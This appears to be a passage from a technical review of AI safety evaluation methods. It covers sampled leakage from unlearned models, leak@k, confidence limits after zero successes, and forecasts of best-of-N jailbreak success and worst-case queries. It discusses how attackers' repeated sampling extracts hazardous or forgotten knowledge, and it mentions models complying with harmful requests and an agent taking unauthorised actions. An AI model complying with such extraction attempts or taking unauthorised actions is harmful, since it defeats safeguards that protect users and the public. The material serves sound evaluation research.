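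One of their models was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the keyword for its question. Under greedy decoding, the model appeared to have forgotten the books, but some sampled answers were correct. For 38% of the questions, the upper confidence limit on the probability of a leak was above 10%. This limit is the highest probability compatible with the samples, so with few samples it can exceed 10% even if none of them leaks. The 38% figure therefore does not establish the paper's claim that sampling retrieves "most if not all" of the unlearned material.

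Scholten and colleagues also drew 1,024 responses to a single question from TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. Some pairs of unlearning methods had identical greedy scores on this question but very different spreads of sampled scores. The scores measured word overlap with the correct answer, which is a poor indicator of leakage on TOFU. In an example from Reisizadeh and colleagues, a model says that an author of historical fiction writes fantasy. The answer is wrong but scores 0.8 out of 1 because it repeats most of the words in the correct answer.

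The same comparison can measure propensity. Scholten and colleagues gave three small models harmful requests from JailbreakBench and had a classifier rate the toxicity of the responses. For all three models, the average rating over 1,024 samples was higher than the rating of the greedy response. A test using only greedy decoding would therefore have made these models look safer than they were for users who received sampled text.

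### Leakage as the number of samples grows

An average over samples does not say what someone gets by asking repeatedly and keeping the best answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues measure this with leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing response among k samples. If S₁, …, S_k are the scores of the k responses, each between 0 and 1, then

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

To estimate it, they draw n responses to each question, where n is at least k, and sort the scores from lowest to highest as s₁, …, s_n, with s₀ = 0. The estimate is

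Σ_j (s_j − s_j₋₁) × [1 − C(j − 1, k) / C(n, k)]

The term in square brackets is the fraction of all possible sets of k responses that contain at least one response ranked j or higher. The sum is therefore the average of the highest score over every possible set of k responses. Suppose four responses score 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. They form six pairs, whose highest scores are 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, so leak@2 is 0.7, although the average score is 0.425. Drawing just k responses and taking the highest score would also be right on average, but the result would vary more from run to run.

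For TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues started with a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then applied several unlearning methods to try to make it forget 20 of them. They drew 200 responses to each of the 400 questions about those 20 authors, and a second model judged whether each response implied the correct answer. Since every response scored 0 or 1, leak@k here equals the average pass@k over the questions. The table gives results for sampling at temperature 1 without a top-p cut-off.

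| Model | leak@1 | leak@8 | leak@32 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 79.1% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 16.9% | 38.0% | 50.8% | 62.2% |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 57.0% | 72.5% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 62.9% | 74.5% |
| NPO with entropy penalty | 24.6% | 51.4% | 65.5% | 76.4% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 43.7% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 37.2% | 60.2% |
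| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.9% | 4.1% |

GradDiff trains the model to give unwanted answers a lower probability while preserving its answers to other questions. NPO penalises the model for giving an unwanted answer a high probability compared with the probability it gave before unlearning. With either method, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rises from a fifth or a quarter with one sample per question to about three quarters or more with 128 samples.

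Much of this increase comes from guessing. The retrained model's training data contained nothing about the 20 authors, yet it answers 62.2% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 attempts. Many questions, such as which genre an author writes in, have only a few plausible answers. Subtracting the retrained model's score gives a better measure of what an unlearned model retains. NPO's lead over the retrained model grows from 3.7 percentage points with one sample to 12.3 with 128, and GradDiff's grows from 9.2 to 21.3. Repeated sampling therefore uncovers knowledge that these two methods left behind, but far less than their raw scores suggest.

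When top-p sampling kept the NPO model close to greedy decoding, it answered a question about an author's name with the same wrong name as the retrained model. Without the top-p cut-off, the most revealing of 128 responses from the NPO model had the correct name, while the retrained model still gave the wrong one, which is good evidence that the knowledge survived. In a test based on BBC news articles, models had to forget that bus route 669 was replacing route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. The unlearned models produced the number 669 within 64 samples, but so did a model that had never seen the article, presumably because 669 is an easy guess.

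BLUR-NPO scores below the retrained model at every number of samples shown. RULE, which Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, scores far below the retrained model. RULE repeatedly samples answers to questions about the material to be forgotten, finds the answers that leak it, and trains the model against them. A model that lacked the facts would still guess some of them, so RULE's score of 4.1% suggests that it has trained the model to avoid the correct answers. That could be enough to protect the information when the model is used, but it doesn't show that the facts are gone from the weights. The test also favours RULE because it uses the questions that RULE trained on. On the news benchmark, where RULE had to generate its own questions from the articles, its score rose from 0.15 with one sample to 0.68 with 128.

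The table also includes a test of a remedy Scholten and colleagues proposed. They added a penalty on entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible tokens, to keep sampled answers close to the greedy one. This reduced the variation in leakage in their own experiments, but in the later comparison, NPO with the penalty leaked slightly more than NPO alone at every number of samples. The two tests used different models and graders, so the penalty may work better in some settings than in others.

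### What greedy scores got right

Greedy decoding also gave evidence of these failures. On TOFU, it produced correct answers to 19.0% of the questions after NPO and 29.5% after GradDiff, compared with 34.3% before any unlearning. An evaluator would be unlikely to judge GradDiff a success from these figures.

The methods also ranked mostly the same under greedy decoding and sampling, and Reisizadeh and colleagues found that the ranking rarely changed with the temperature, the top-p threshold or the number of samples. One exception was LoUK, which leaked less than BLUR-NPO with 64 samples but more with 128, where its score was 12 times its one-sample score. Another was the retrained model, which leaked slightly less than BLUR-NPO under greedy decoding (8.3% against 9.5%) but more under sampling (16.8% against 11.1%). Greedy scores may often be good enough for choosing between methods, but a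 rule-out claim depends on the actual leak rate.

Average scores can also stay the same while the behaviour behind them changes. After NPO, the model leaked on 19.0% of questions under greedy decoding and in 20.5% of samples. These rates are close because two opposite changes nearly cancel out. Sampling leaked in 10.7% of responses to questions where the greedy answer was safe, but in only 62.4% of responses to questions where the greedy answer leaked. The average is 0.81 × 0.107 + 0.19 × 0.624, or about 20.5%. Someone who asks each question many times gains from the new leaks and loses almost nothing from the occasional safe responses, because an answer that appears in 62% of samples is almost certain to turn up within a few tries.

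### How the settings affect leakage

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that the top-p threshold affects leakage more than temperature does. On TOFU, a threshold of 0.2 kept leakage almost constant as the number of samples grew, even at a temperature of 1, whereas leakage rose at a temperature of 0.2 with no cut-off. The first result is expected because a threshold of 0.2 removes every alternative whenever the most likely token has a probability of at least 20%, so the output stays close to greedy decoding however many samples the evaluator draws.

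The second result is more informative about the models. At a temperature of 0.2, a token with a probability of 3% is almost never sampled if its rival has 97%, but a token with 40% is still sampled about a quarter of the time if its rival has 50%. Leaks at this temperature therefore suggest that the training often moved the forgotten answer out of first place but left it close behind the leading one.

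The first few tokens can determine the whole answer. In one example from the news benchmark, the fact to be unlearned was that a practical driving test in Northern Ireland costs £45.50. Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 500 responses and examined the tokens in those that contained the price. After the pound sign, the "4" had an average probability of about 18%. The probability of the correct token rose to 64% in the middle of the number and to 86% near its end. These averages come from only two outputs. A price that begins with £4 can also continue in only a limited number of ways, so a model that had never been trained on the article might show some of the same increase.

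Still, this pattern would greatly affect how easily sampling finds an answer. Suppose an answer takes five tokens. If each has a probability of 18%, the complete answer appears about once in 5,300 samples. If only the first has a probability of 18% and the other four have 80% each, it appears about once in 14. Evaluators who can see the model's probabilities could look for such a token directly instead of waiting for a sample to include it.

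### Hazardous knowledge and broken models

The same researchers tested unlearning on the biology questions of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. After unlearning with RMU, a method that disrupts the model's internal representation of the unwanted material, the model leaked more as they drew more samples. Repeated guessing inflates multiple-choice scores, but Reisizadeh and colleagues also asked for free-form answers, which another model graded. Leakage again grew with the number of samples when the temperature was 1 and there was no cut-off, but there was almost none when the temperature and cut-off were both 0.2. The grader gave partial credit for relevant knowledge that did not directly support the correct answer, so a higher score did not necessarily mean a correct response.

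After NPO, accuracy on WMDP stayed at 26% for every number of samples and every setting, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time. Its free-form responses were gibberish. An evaluator cannot tell whether the knowledge is gone when a model can only write gibberish about a subject, even if its score does not rise with more samples. The training may have damaged the model's ability to answer but left some of the knowledge in place, where further training could make it usable again.

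### When 20 samples give the same answer as one

In contrast to these large differences, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found almost none when they replaced a single answer with a vote. Their paper, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could plausibly lead to serious harm if a doctor acted on them. For eight models, the researchers compared one greedy answer with the most common of 20 sampled answers. They drew only five samples from one DeepSeek model and three from another.

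With no supporting text, the vote raised average accuracy from 79.3% for single answers to 80.0%, a gain of between one and two questions out of 200. The rate of high-risk errors fell from 9.4% to 9.1%. With passages retrieved from a radiology reference site, the vote raised accuracy from 80.8% to 81.2% and lowered high-risk errors from 7.4% to 6.9%. With a clinician's written explanation plus one distracting sentence, accuracy was 94.5% for single answers and 94.6% for the vote.

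Voting changed so little because the samples mostly agreed. Wind and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 means every sample chose the same option, and the average with no supporting text was 0.967. The samples often agreed even when the models were wrong. Under the vote, 9.1% of all answers were high-risk errors, and about three quarters of these (6.9% of all answers) had an agreement of at least 0.8. No voting rule could correct most of these high-agreement errors. Wang and colleagues reported large gains from voting on school mathematics with a model whose wrong answers differed more from sample to sample.

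Wind and colleagues also combined the answers of three different models by vote, but this did not solve the problem either. These ensembles did better than the average of the 34 models in the full study, but on average no better than their own best member. Without supporting text, all three members of an ensemble chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of the questions.

Better information helped much more than voting. Across all 34 models, a clinician's explanation without the distracting sentence raised average accuracy from 73.5% to 94.1% and cut high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. The clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote the explanations, so this is an upper limit on what good evidence could do, and a hospital should expect less. The result still suggests that repeated sampling alone is not a complete attempt at elicitation, because voting over 20 attempts will not supply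 a fact that the model needs and lacks.

The high-risk error rate under voting also leaves out questions where a dangerous option appears in only two of 20 samples, even though a clinician who asked once would have a one in ten chance of receiving that option.

### Requiring agreement between samples

For longer answers, how often a behaviour appears can depend heavily on how much agreement the combining method requires. Ghosh and colleagues built new texts from passages shared by several responses and tested two agreement thresholds on short biographies. With five responses from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, a threshold of 0.3 keeps material that appears in at least two of them, and a threshold of 0.5 requires at least three.

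In a version of the test where both thresholds led to the same number of refusals, the higher threshold reduced the average number of false claims per biography from 6.95 to 3.50 and the average number of true claims from 20.73 to 17.44. About half of the claims it removed were therefore true. Anything that appeared in only one response was already missing at the lower threshold. An evaluator looking for rare knowledge would need a threshold of 0.2, which would keep such material but would also keep each response's fabrications.

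The effect was much larger when Ghosh and colleagues asked for scientific references supporting false claims, a request the model should refuse. Individual responses from the Qwen model complied with 76% of these requests on average, while the combined responses complied with 19% at the lower threshold and 11% at the higher one. The method removes content that the responses do not share, and the invented references differed between responses, so little was left. This is good for a product that should not invent references, but an evaluation of the combined text alone would have measured 11% for a behaviour that most individual responses showed.

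Ghosh and colleagues also compared voting with pass@5 on mathematics problems. On the MATH benchmark, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 59% by voting over five responses, while at least one of the five was correct on 70% of the problems. For the Qwen model, the figures were 68% and 74%. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a harder competition, the Llama model reached 23% by voting and 33% on pass@5, while the Qwen model reached 20% on both. That year's competition had only 30 problems, so the Llama model's ten-point difference is three problems.

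Asking the model to check the places where its own responses disagreed recovered part of the difference, raising the Llama model's score on MATH from 59% to 65%. Ghosh and colleagues examined 25 problems on which this method failed even though at least one of the five responses was correct. On average, only 1.3 of the five were correct, and the model's checks had rejected all the correct ones. These rejected answers were mostly rare ones, which an evaluator of rare abilities is trying to find.

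### When the model weights its own votes

Cheng and colleagues compared plain voting with votes weighted by the model's own ratings. They drew 100 responses to each of 500 mathematics problems from two versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a base model trained only to predict text and a chat model trained further to follow instructions. Of the ratings they tried as weights, the most reliable came from asking the model whether each solution was correct.

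A poor rating can let a single response decide a weighted vote. One of the ratings was the probability of the complete solution raised to the fourth power. If one of 100 solutions is ten times as probable as each of the others, it gets 10,000 times the weight of each and outweighs the others combined. Probabilities of long solutions often differ by much more than a factor of ten. Voting with this rating did especially badly with the base model.

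The same researchers also used the ratings while the model was writing, which changes the set of responses available to vote on. One method, sequential Monte Carlo, extends 100 partial solutions in parallel and, every 50 tokens, copies the highly rated ones and drops others. Another, Markov chain Monte Carlo, rewrites a finished solution from a random point onward and uses the ratings to decide whether to keep the new version. It repeats this ten times for each response.

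When the rating was the model's judgement of its own correctness, sequential Monte Carlo lowered the base model's accuracy from 48.8% with ordinary sampling to 33.7%, while Markov chain Monte Carlo raised it to 55.2%. Sequential Monte Carlo had discarded variety too early, leaving about 13 distinct responses per problem, compared with nearly 100 for Markov chain Monte Carlo. If a rating is unreliable on unfinished responses, the method can discard a rare correct approach before the model completes it.

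On the chat model, all three figures were between 80% and 82%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that instruction training had already concentrated the model's probability on correct answers, leaving less for a decoding method to improve. These results come from one small model and one kind of problem, and the rewriting method used much more computation per response than ordinary sampling. But they show that an elaborate search can elicit less than plain sampling, so an evaluation that tries only one search method may not elicit the model's best performance.

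### From a leaked answer to a finished task

Nearly all of these experiments use questions whose answers are a name, a number or a short paragraph. An attacker carrying out a harmful plan usually needs many correct pieces and has to know which ones are correct. Suppose a plan needs ten facts, and each appears independently in 10% of responses. An attacker who can check each fact separately needs about 100 responses in total, but one who can check only the finished plan needs all ten to be right in the same attempt, which happens once in ten billion attempts.

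Like pass@k, leak@k measures what someone could obtain if they could check the answers. A user with 128 responses about an author the model was meant to forget does not have the correct answers that the researchers used to measure leakage.

In other respects the experiments may understate the risk. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that their method evaluates outputs only for fixed inputs, and a different wording might elicit an answer that did not appear in 1,024 responses to the original question. The models in the unlearning tests had at most seven billion parameters and no tools, so the results provide little evidence about how much decoding matters for a large model that can search for information, test its work and correct its mistakes.

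Long tasks also take much more compute to repeat. In the TOFU experiment, generating 200 responses to each of 400 questions took about ten minutes. A single attempt at The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network, can use up to 100 million tokens, so 200 attempts could use up to 20 billion.

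## What a limited number of samples can show

An evaluator may be able to run only five or ten attempts at a long task, and rarely runs more than a few hundred even at a short question. Evaluators have to use these small samples to estimate how often a model succeeds, and sometimes how often it would succeed over thousands of times as many attempts.

### When every attempt fails

Suppose a model attempts a task n times, independently, and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^n. A high success rate would make so many failures in a row very unlikely, so evaluators can rule out every p for which this probability is below 5%. The highest rate that remains is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is

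p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all n independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so for large n the limit is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 failures, the success rate could still be as high as 3%. After five failures, the number of attempts AISI made at The Last Ones, it could still be as high as 45%, using the exact equation because 3/n is inaccurate for so few attempts.

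A run of n failures can't rule out a success rate of p_max, at which n attempts would all fail 5% of the time. At that rate, someone else making n attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and someone making k attempts would have a chance of 1 − 0.05^(k/n). The table applies this formula to an attacker who can make 100 attempts.

| Failures in the evaluation | Upper limit on the success rate | Attacker's chance of success at that limit |
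|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 95% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

To limit the attacker's chance to 5%, the evaluator needs about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker has, all of them failures.

The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not the probability that the success rate is below the limit in a particular case. Bayes' rule can give that probability, but it needs a starting assumption. If every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, after n failures there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), which is nearly the same limit. An evaluator with other reasons to think that the model lacks the ability could start from lower expectations and reach a lower limit, but the conclusion would then rest partly on those reasons.

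The calculation also assumes that the attempts have no common cause of failure. If there is a 10% chance that a broken tool makes success impossible, the evaluation has at most a 90% chance of detecting the ability, no matter how many attempts the model makes.

### Estimating a low rate

When some attempts succeed, evaluators can put both a lower and an upper limit on the success rate. Suppose an agent takes an unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. The exact 95% interval, called the Clopper–Pearson interval, runs from 4.0% to 14.6%. The lower limit is the true rate at which 10 or more such runs would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which 10 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

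An error of five percentage points matters little when the rate is 50%, but it makes an estimate of 1% useless. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) cites statistical work on rare events in which the margin of error is judged relative to the rate itself. For a low rate, the standard error divided by the rate is about 1/√c, where c is the number of successes. Ten successes give a relative error of about 32%, and reducing it to 10% takes about 100 successes. At a rate of one in 1,000, that means about 100,000 attempts. For rates below about one in 100,000, evaluators usually need methods that use the model's own token probabilities instead of counting successes.

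### Many samples, few tasks

If a model fails all 1,000 attempts in an evaluation, 100 at each of ten tasks, the evaluator can't conclude that its success rate in the whole field is below 0.3%. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on one tenth of the tasks in a field and never on the rest, so that its average success rate is 5%. An evaluator who picks one task at random and runs it 1,000 times has a 90% chance of seeing no successes. The limit of 0.3% is then correct for that task but far too low for the field. With 20 tasks and 50 attempts at each, the chance of seeing no successes is still 12%. With 1,000 different tasks and one attempt at each, it is practically zero.

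The number of tasks matters more than the number of attempts when a claim is about a whole field. If a model fails every attempt at 20 tasks, it might still be able to solve 14% of the tasks in the field. Even this limit assumes that the 20 tasks are a random sample of the field, which hand-picked tasks are not.

The general formula depends on ρ, the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same task. For estimating an average success rate, n attempts at each task count for only as much as

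n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent attempts at different tasks. If ρ is 0.3, then 100 attempts at a task count for about three.

### Forecasting the most dangerous query

The same problem arises with different wordings of a request, because a wording outside the test set may have a much higher elicitation probability than any wording in it. Jones and colleagues developed a method for forecasting how high that probability will be.

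Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest elicitation probability is an estimate of Q(1,000), and the tenth highest is an estimate of Q(100). The aim is to forecast something like Q(100,000) from these. Jones and colleagues first convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. It is −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, −1.5 for 1% and 0.4 for 50%. In extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, the maximum of a large sample tends towards one of three patterns under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls in a straight line as the score rises:

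log(share above ψ) = aψ + b

Here the slope a is negative. Setting the share to 1/n gives −(log n + b)/a, the score that one query in n exceeds. To make a forecast, the method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, extends the line to the number of queries of interest, and converts the score back into a probability. The paper supports its choice of the Gumbel pattern with an analogy to how a model's prediction error falls during training, which makes the choice plausible but doesn't prove it.

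Suppose the fitted line gives a probability of 10⁻⁶ for the one-in-100 query and 10⁻⁴ for the one-in-1,000 query. Going from one in 100 to one in 1,000 multiplies the exponent by two thirds, and because the line is straight, each further tenfold step does the same. The forecast is therefore 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for 10,000 queries and 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, for 100,000.

Jones and colleagues forecast three measures of risk. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, and Q(n) is their forecast of it. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. They calculate it by finding the n at which Q(n) equals the threshold and taking 1/n. Aggregate risk is the probability that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once:

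1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ greatly. If each of 10,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, the worst-query risk is only 0.01%, but the aggregate risk is 63%. If one query has a probability of 50% and the other 9,999 have a probability of zero, both risks are 50%, and a developer who finds that query can try to fix the model's response to it.

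### How accurate the query forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues used questions about 19 dangerous substances. A second model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers split these into test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that stood in for deployment. In most of these experiments, they computed the probability that the model would give one particular harmful answer, or a keyword within it, rather than sampling answers. Computing this probability takes a single pass through the model.

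The researchers compared their method with a simpler one, the log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the test-set scores and extrapolates from it. The table gives each method's average error in powers of ten, then as the equivalent factor. The aggregate forecasts all used 1,000 test queries and extended to 500,000 queries, which the researchers drew with replacement from the 100,000.

| Measure | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal |
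|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.67 (a factor of 47) | 2.37 (a factor of 235) |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.80 (a factor of 6) | 3.66 (a factor of 4,500) |
| Aggregate risk | 1.29 (a factor of 19) | 2.52 (a factor of 333) |

The new method was more accurate on all three measures, but its typical error, a factor of 47, is still large. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value. If this figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. The new method's average error for worst-query risk fell from 2.0 powers of ten with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. The log-normal method hardly improved with more queries, and its forecasts of behaviour frequency got worse, presumably because it fits the many ordinary queries and the extreme ones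 follow a different curve.

Much of the remaining error comes from relying on so few values. The highest score in a test of 1,000 queries is used to estimate the score that one query in 1,000 would reach. By chance, the true frequency of a score that high could be anywhere from one in 330 to one in 20,000, and even that range covers only 90% of cases.

A forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is. The new method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of the main tests, and the log-normal method did so in 72%. In a separate test, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose between safe and unsafe actions under many different system prompts, the figures for groups of ten questions were 22% and 80%. The new method therefore tends to overestimate the risk, but a developer who used it for a rule-out claim would still have been too optimistic in about a third of the main tests. A rule-out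 claim needs an upper limit on the forecast, but Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work.

Researchers also ran a smaller test that is closer to what a user would see. They sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted the answers that contained a keyword. Forecasts of the highest probability among up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the highest probability in the test set would also be the highest in the larger set gave an error of 0.47. In the cases that matter most, where the highest probability was below 50% in the test set and above 50% in the larger set, the forecast also exceeded 50% three quarters of the time.

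### Why success across many tasks follows a power law

Other forecasts keep the tasks fixed and predict how results change with more attempts. In the unlearning experiments, for example, leakage was still rising at 128 samples per question, and an evaluator might want to know how high it would be at 10,000.

For a single task, the probability that k attempts all fail shrinks exponentially with k. But when researchers averaged over many tasks, the unsolved share shrank much more slowly, as a power of k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both can be true.

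After k attempts per task, the model has probably solved most tasks with a success rate well above 1/k and few with a rate well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of tasks with a success rate below 1/k. If the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), that share follows a power law, proportional to k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues prove this and, under mild conditions, the converse, that a power law in the average across tasks implies a density of this form near zero.

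If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). That is 9% after 10 attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000. A single task with a 5% success rate has a 60% chance of remaining unsolved after 10 attempts, a 0.6% chance after 100 and practically none after 1,000. Over many attempts, the share of unsolved tasks falls more slowly than the single task's chance because the tasks that remain are the harder ones.

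Schaeffer and colleagues checked this against existing records of small models repeatedly attempting 128 mathematics problems and of repeated attempts to get several models to comply with 159 harmful requests. The failure rate on each problem or request fell exponentially, while the average across them generally followed a power law. Llama 3 8B was the exception, as its average success rate rose faster than any power law allows. It had complied with every request within the sampling budget, so it had no requests with very low success rates to slow the rise.

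How the average grows over many attempts depends on the tasks that an evaluation with few attempts measures worst. With 100 attempts per task, a task with a success rate of one in 200 will more often than not show no successes, just like a task with a rate of one in a million. To address this, Schaeffer and colleagues fit a single distribution of success rates to all the tasks. Their method treats a task with no successes as having a rate between zero and the smallest rate the sample could resolve. On artificial data with a known exponent, it estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of a line fitted to the averages.

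A new benchmark may not have such a tail. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear partly because designers choose problems with a wide spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers pay more attention to results that show a neat pattern.

### Forecasting more attempts at the same tasks

The most common way to forecast pass@k is to plot it against k on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. Kazdan and colleagues list several faults in this method. The standard way of fitting the line assumes that the points are independent and equally noisy, but they all come from the same samples, and some are much noisier than others. The line also has no upper limit, and in their tests it often predicted pass rates above 100%.

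Even if the curve eventually follows a power law, a small sample may show a different one. Suppose the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is 0.95/k + 0.05/k^0.1. The first term dominates at small k, and the unsolved share falls from 100% after one attempt to 13% after ten. Extending that trend to 1,000 attempts gives 0.2%, but the true figure is 2.6%, because by then the second term accounts for nearly all of the unsolved share.

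Kazdan and colleagues model the tasks instead of the averages. They assume that success rates follow a beta distribution, the family of curves that Bay and Yearick used, with parameters α and β. The probability of s successes in n attempts at a task is then

C(n, s) × B(s + α, n − s + β) / B(α, β)

where B is a standard mathematical function called the beta function. They choose the α and β that make the observed counts most probable and calculate pass@k from the fitted distribution. The formula treats a task with no successes in 100 attempts as exactly that, and not as a task with a success rate of zero. It also allows a different number of attempts for each task, so they give each new attempt to the task with the fewest successes so far.

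The method was tested on recorded attempts at mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful requests, with 10,000 attempts at each. Given an average of one to 100 attempts per task, it predicted pass@k for k up to 1,000 more accurately than two earlier methods. These tests on real data couldn't separate the benefit of concentrating on hard tasks from that of the better fit. They also can't show whether the method works for success rates below about one in 10,000, because 10,000 attempts are too few to measure such rates reliably.

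Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit the same distribution and use it in a simpler formula, which they call SABER. Let S_n be the share of tasks with at least one success in n attempts. Since the unsolved share shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α) when N is large, dividing its value at N by its value at n cancels the unknown constant, which leaves

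S_N ≈ 1 − (1 − S_n)(n/N)^α

Suppose a model has succeeded at least once on 40% of tasks after 100 attempts at each, and the fitted α is 0.3. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies the unsolved share by 0.1^0.3, or almost exactly one half. The unsolved share falls from 60% to 30%, so S_1000 is about 70%. If the model fails a task in all of its first 100 attempts, it has about an even chance of solving it at least once in the next 900.

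A larger α means faster progress on the unsolved tasks, although one passage in the paper contains the opposite claim, which is wrong. The forecast becomes very sensitive to α when it extends far beyond the data. With α between 0.2 and 0.4, S_1000 in the example is between 62% and 76%, which is a tolerable range. But the number of attempts needed to succeed at least once on 95% of tasks is about 50,000 with α = 0.4, 400,000 with α = 0.3 and 25 million with α = 0.2.

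### How accurate the SABER forecasts were

Feng and colleagues tested the formula on 159 harmful requests in 12 set-ups, combining three ways of varying the requests, two models and two automatic graders. They drew 10,000 samples per request to establish the true values, then predicted S_1000 from 100 samples per request. For comparison, they put each request's observed success rate into the pass@k formula, which assigns zero probability of success to any request with no observed successes.

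SABER's average error was 1.66 percentage points, according to the abstract and the 12 errors in the paper's main table, although the introduction gives 1.25. The simpler calculation had an average error of 12.04 points. SABER's forecast was too low in nine of the 12 set-ups, too high in two and exact in one. Its largest error was a forecast of 82.5% when the true value was 88.6%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate, which is more dangerous in a safety evaluation than the tendency to overestimate that Jones and colleagues found in their own method.

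In these tests, successes were common by 1,000 attempts, with true values of S_1000 ranging from 72% to 100%. An error of two percentage points hardly matters at 90%, but it would make a forecast of 1% worthless. The method also can't make a useful forecast if no task has produced a success yet. The observed counts are then most probable if every task is impossible, so the fit pushes α towards zero and the forecast is zero for any number of attempts. An evaluator who has seen only failures has to go back to the rule of three.

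The fitted distributions also show that repeated attempts at the same request add little to an estimate of the average success rate. In one set-up, the fitted beta distribution had α = 0.37 and β = 2.14, which gives a correlation of 1/(α + β + 1) = 0.28 between two attempts at the same request. At that correlation, 100 attempts at each of the 159 requests, or 15,900 in all, estimate the average only about as precisely as 540 independent attempts at different requests.

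Forecasts of S_N benefit less from adding tasks, because they depend on the tail of low success rates, and seeing that tail requires repeated attempts at each task. Using about 8,000 samples in total, Feng and colleagues found average errors of 2.15 points with 50 samples on each of 159 requests, 2.19 with 100 on each of 80, and 2.27 with 200 on each of 40.

### When the assumptions fail

Jones and colleagues assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries. This was true in their experiments, because both sets came from the same 100,000 queries. In practice, users find new applications, and attackers change their wording when something fails. Suppose one deployment query in 1,000 comes from users who word their requests in a way the test set doesn't include, and half of these requests succeed. Among 90,000 deployment queries, about 90 would come from this group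 and about 45 would succeed, but a line fitted to the ten highest test scores would contain no information about them.

The forecasts of pass@k assume that attempts are independent and have the same success rate. Kazdan and colleagues point out that this excludes methods in which the model or its user learns from earlier failures, such as repairing a program after reading its error messages. With a constant success rate of 0.1%, 30 attempts have a 3% chance of producing at least one success. If the rate instead starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points after each failure, the chance is 37%. A forecast that assumes independent attempts is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent and skilled attacker, or an agent that can revise its own work, could achieve.

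Some tasks may be impossible, but a beta distribution assumes that every task has a success rate above zero, so S_N always approaches 100% as N grows. Feng and colleagues give an extended formula in which a share π of the tasks is impossible and S_N levels off at 1 − π. π is hard to estimate because a task with a success rate of one in 10,000 has a 99% chance of showing no successes in 100 attempts, which makes it look the same as an impossible task. In the example with S_100 = 40% and α = 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts was 70%, but if half of the tasks were impossible, the true value could not exceed 50%.

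Ignoring impossible tasks makes a forecast too high, which is safer than making it too low. A forecast can be too low when the evaluator samples with a top-p threshold, which may give some answers a probability of zero. The evaluator could correctly conclude that many tasks are impossible with the threshold, but someone who samples from the same model without it might still solve them.

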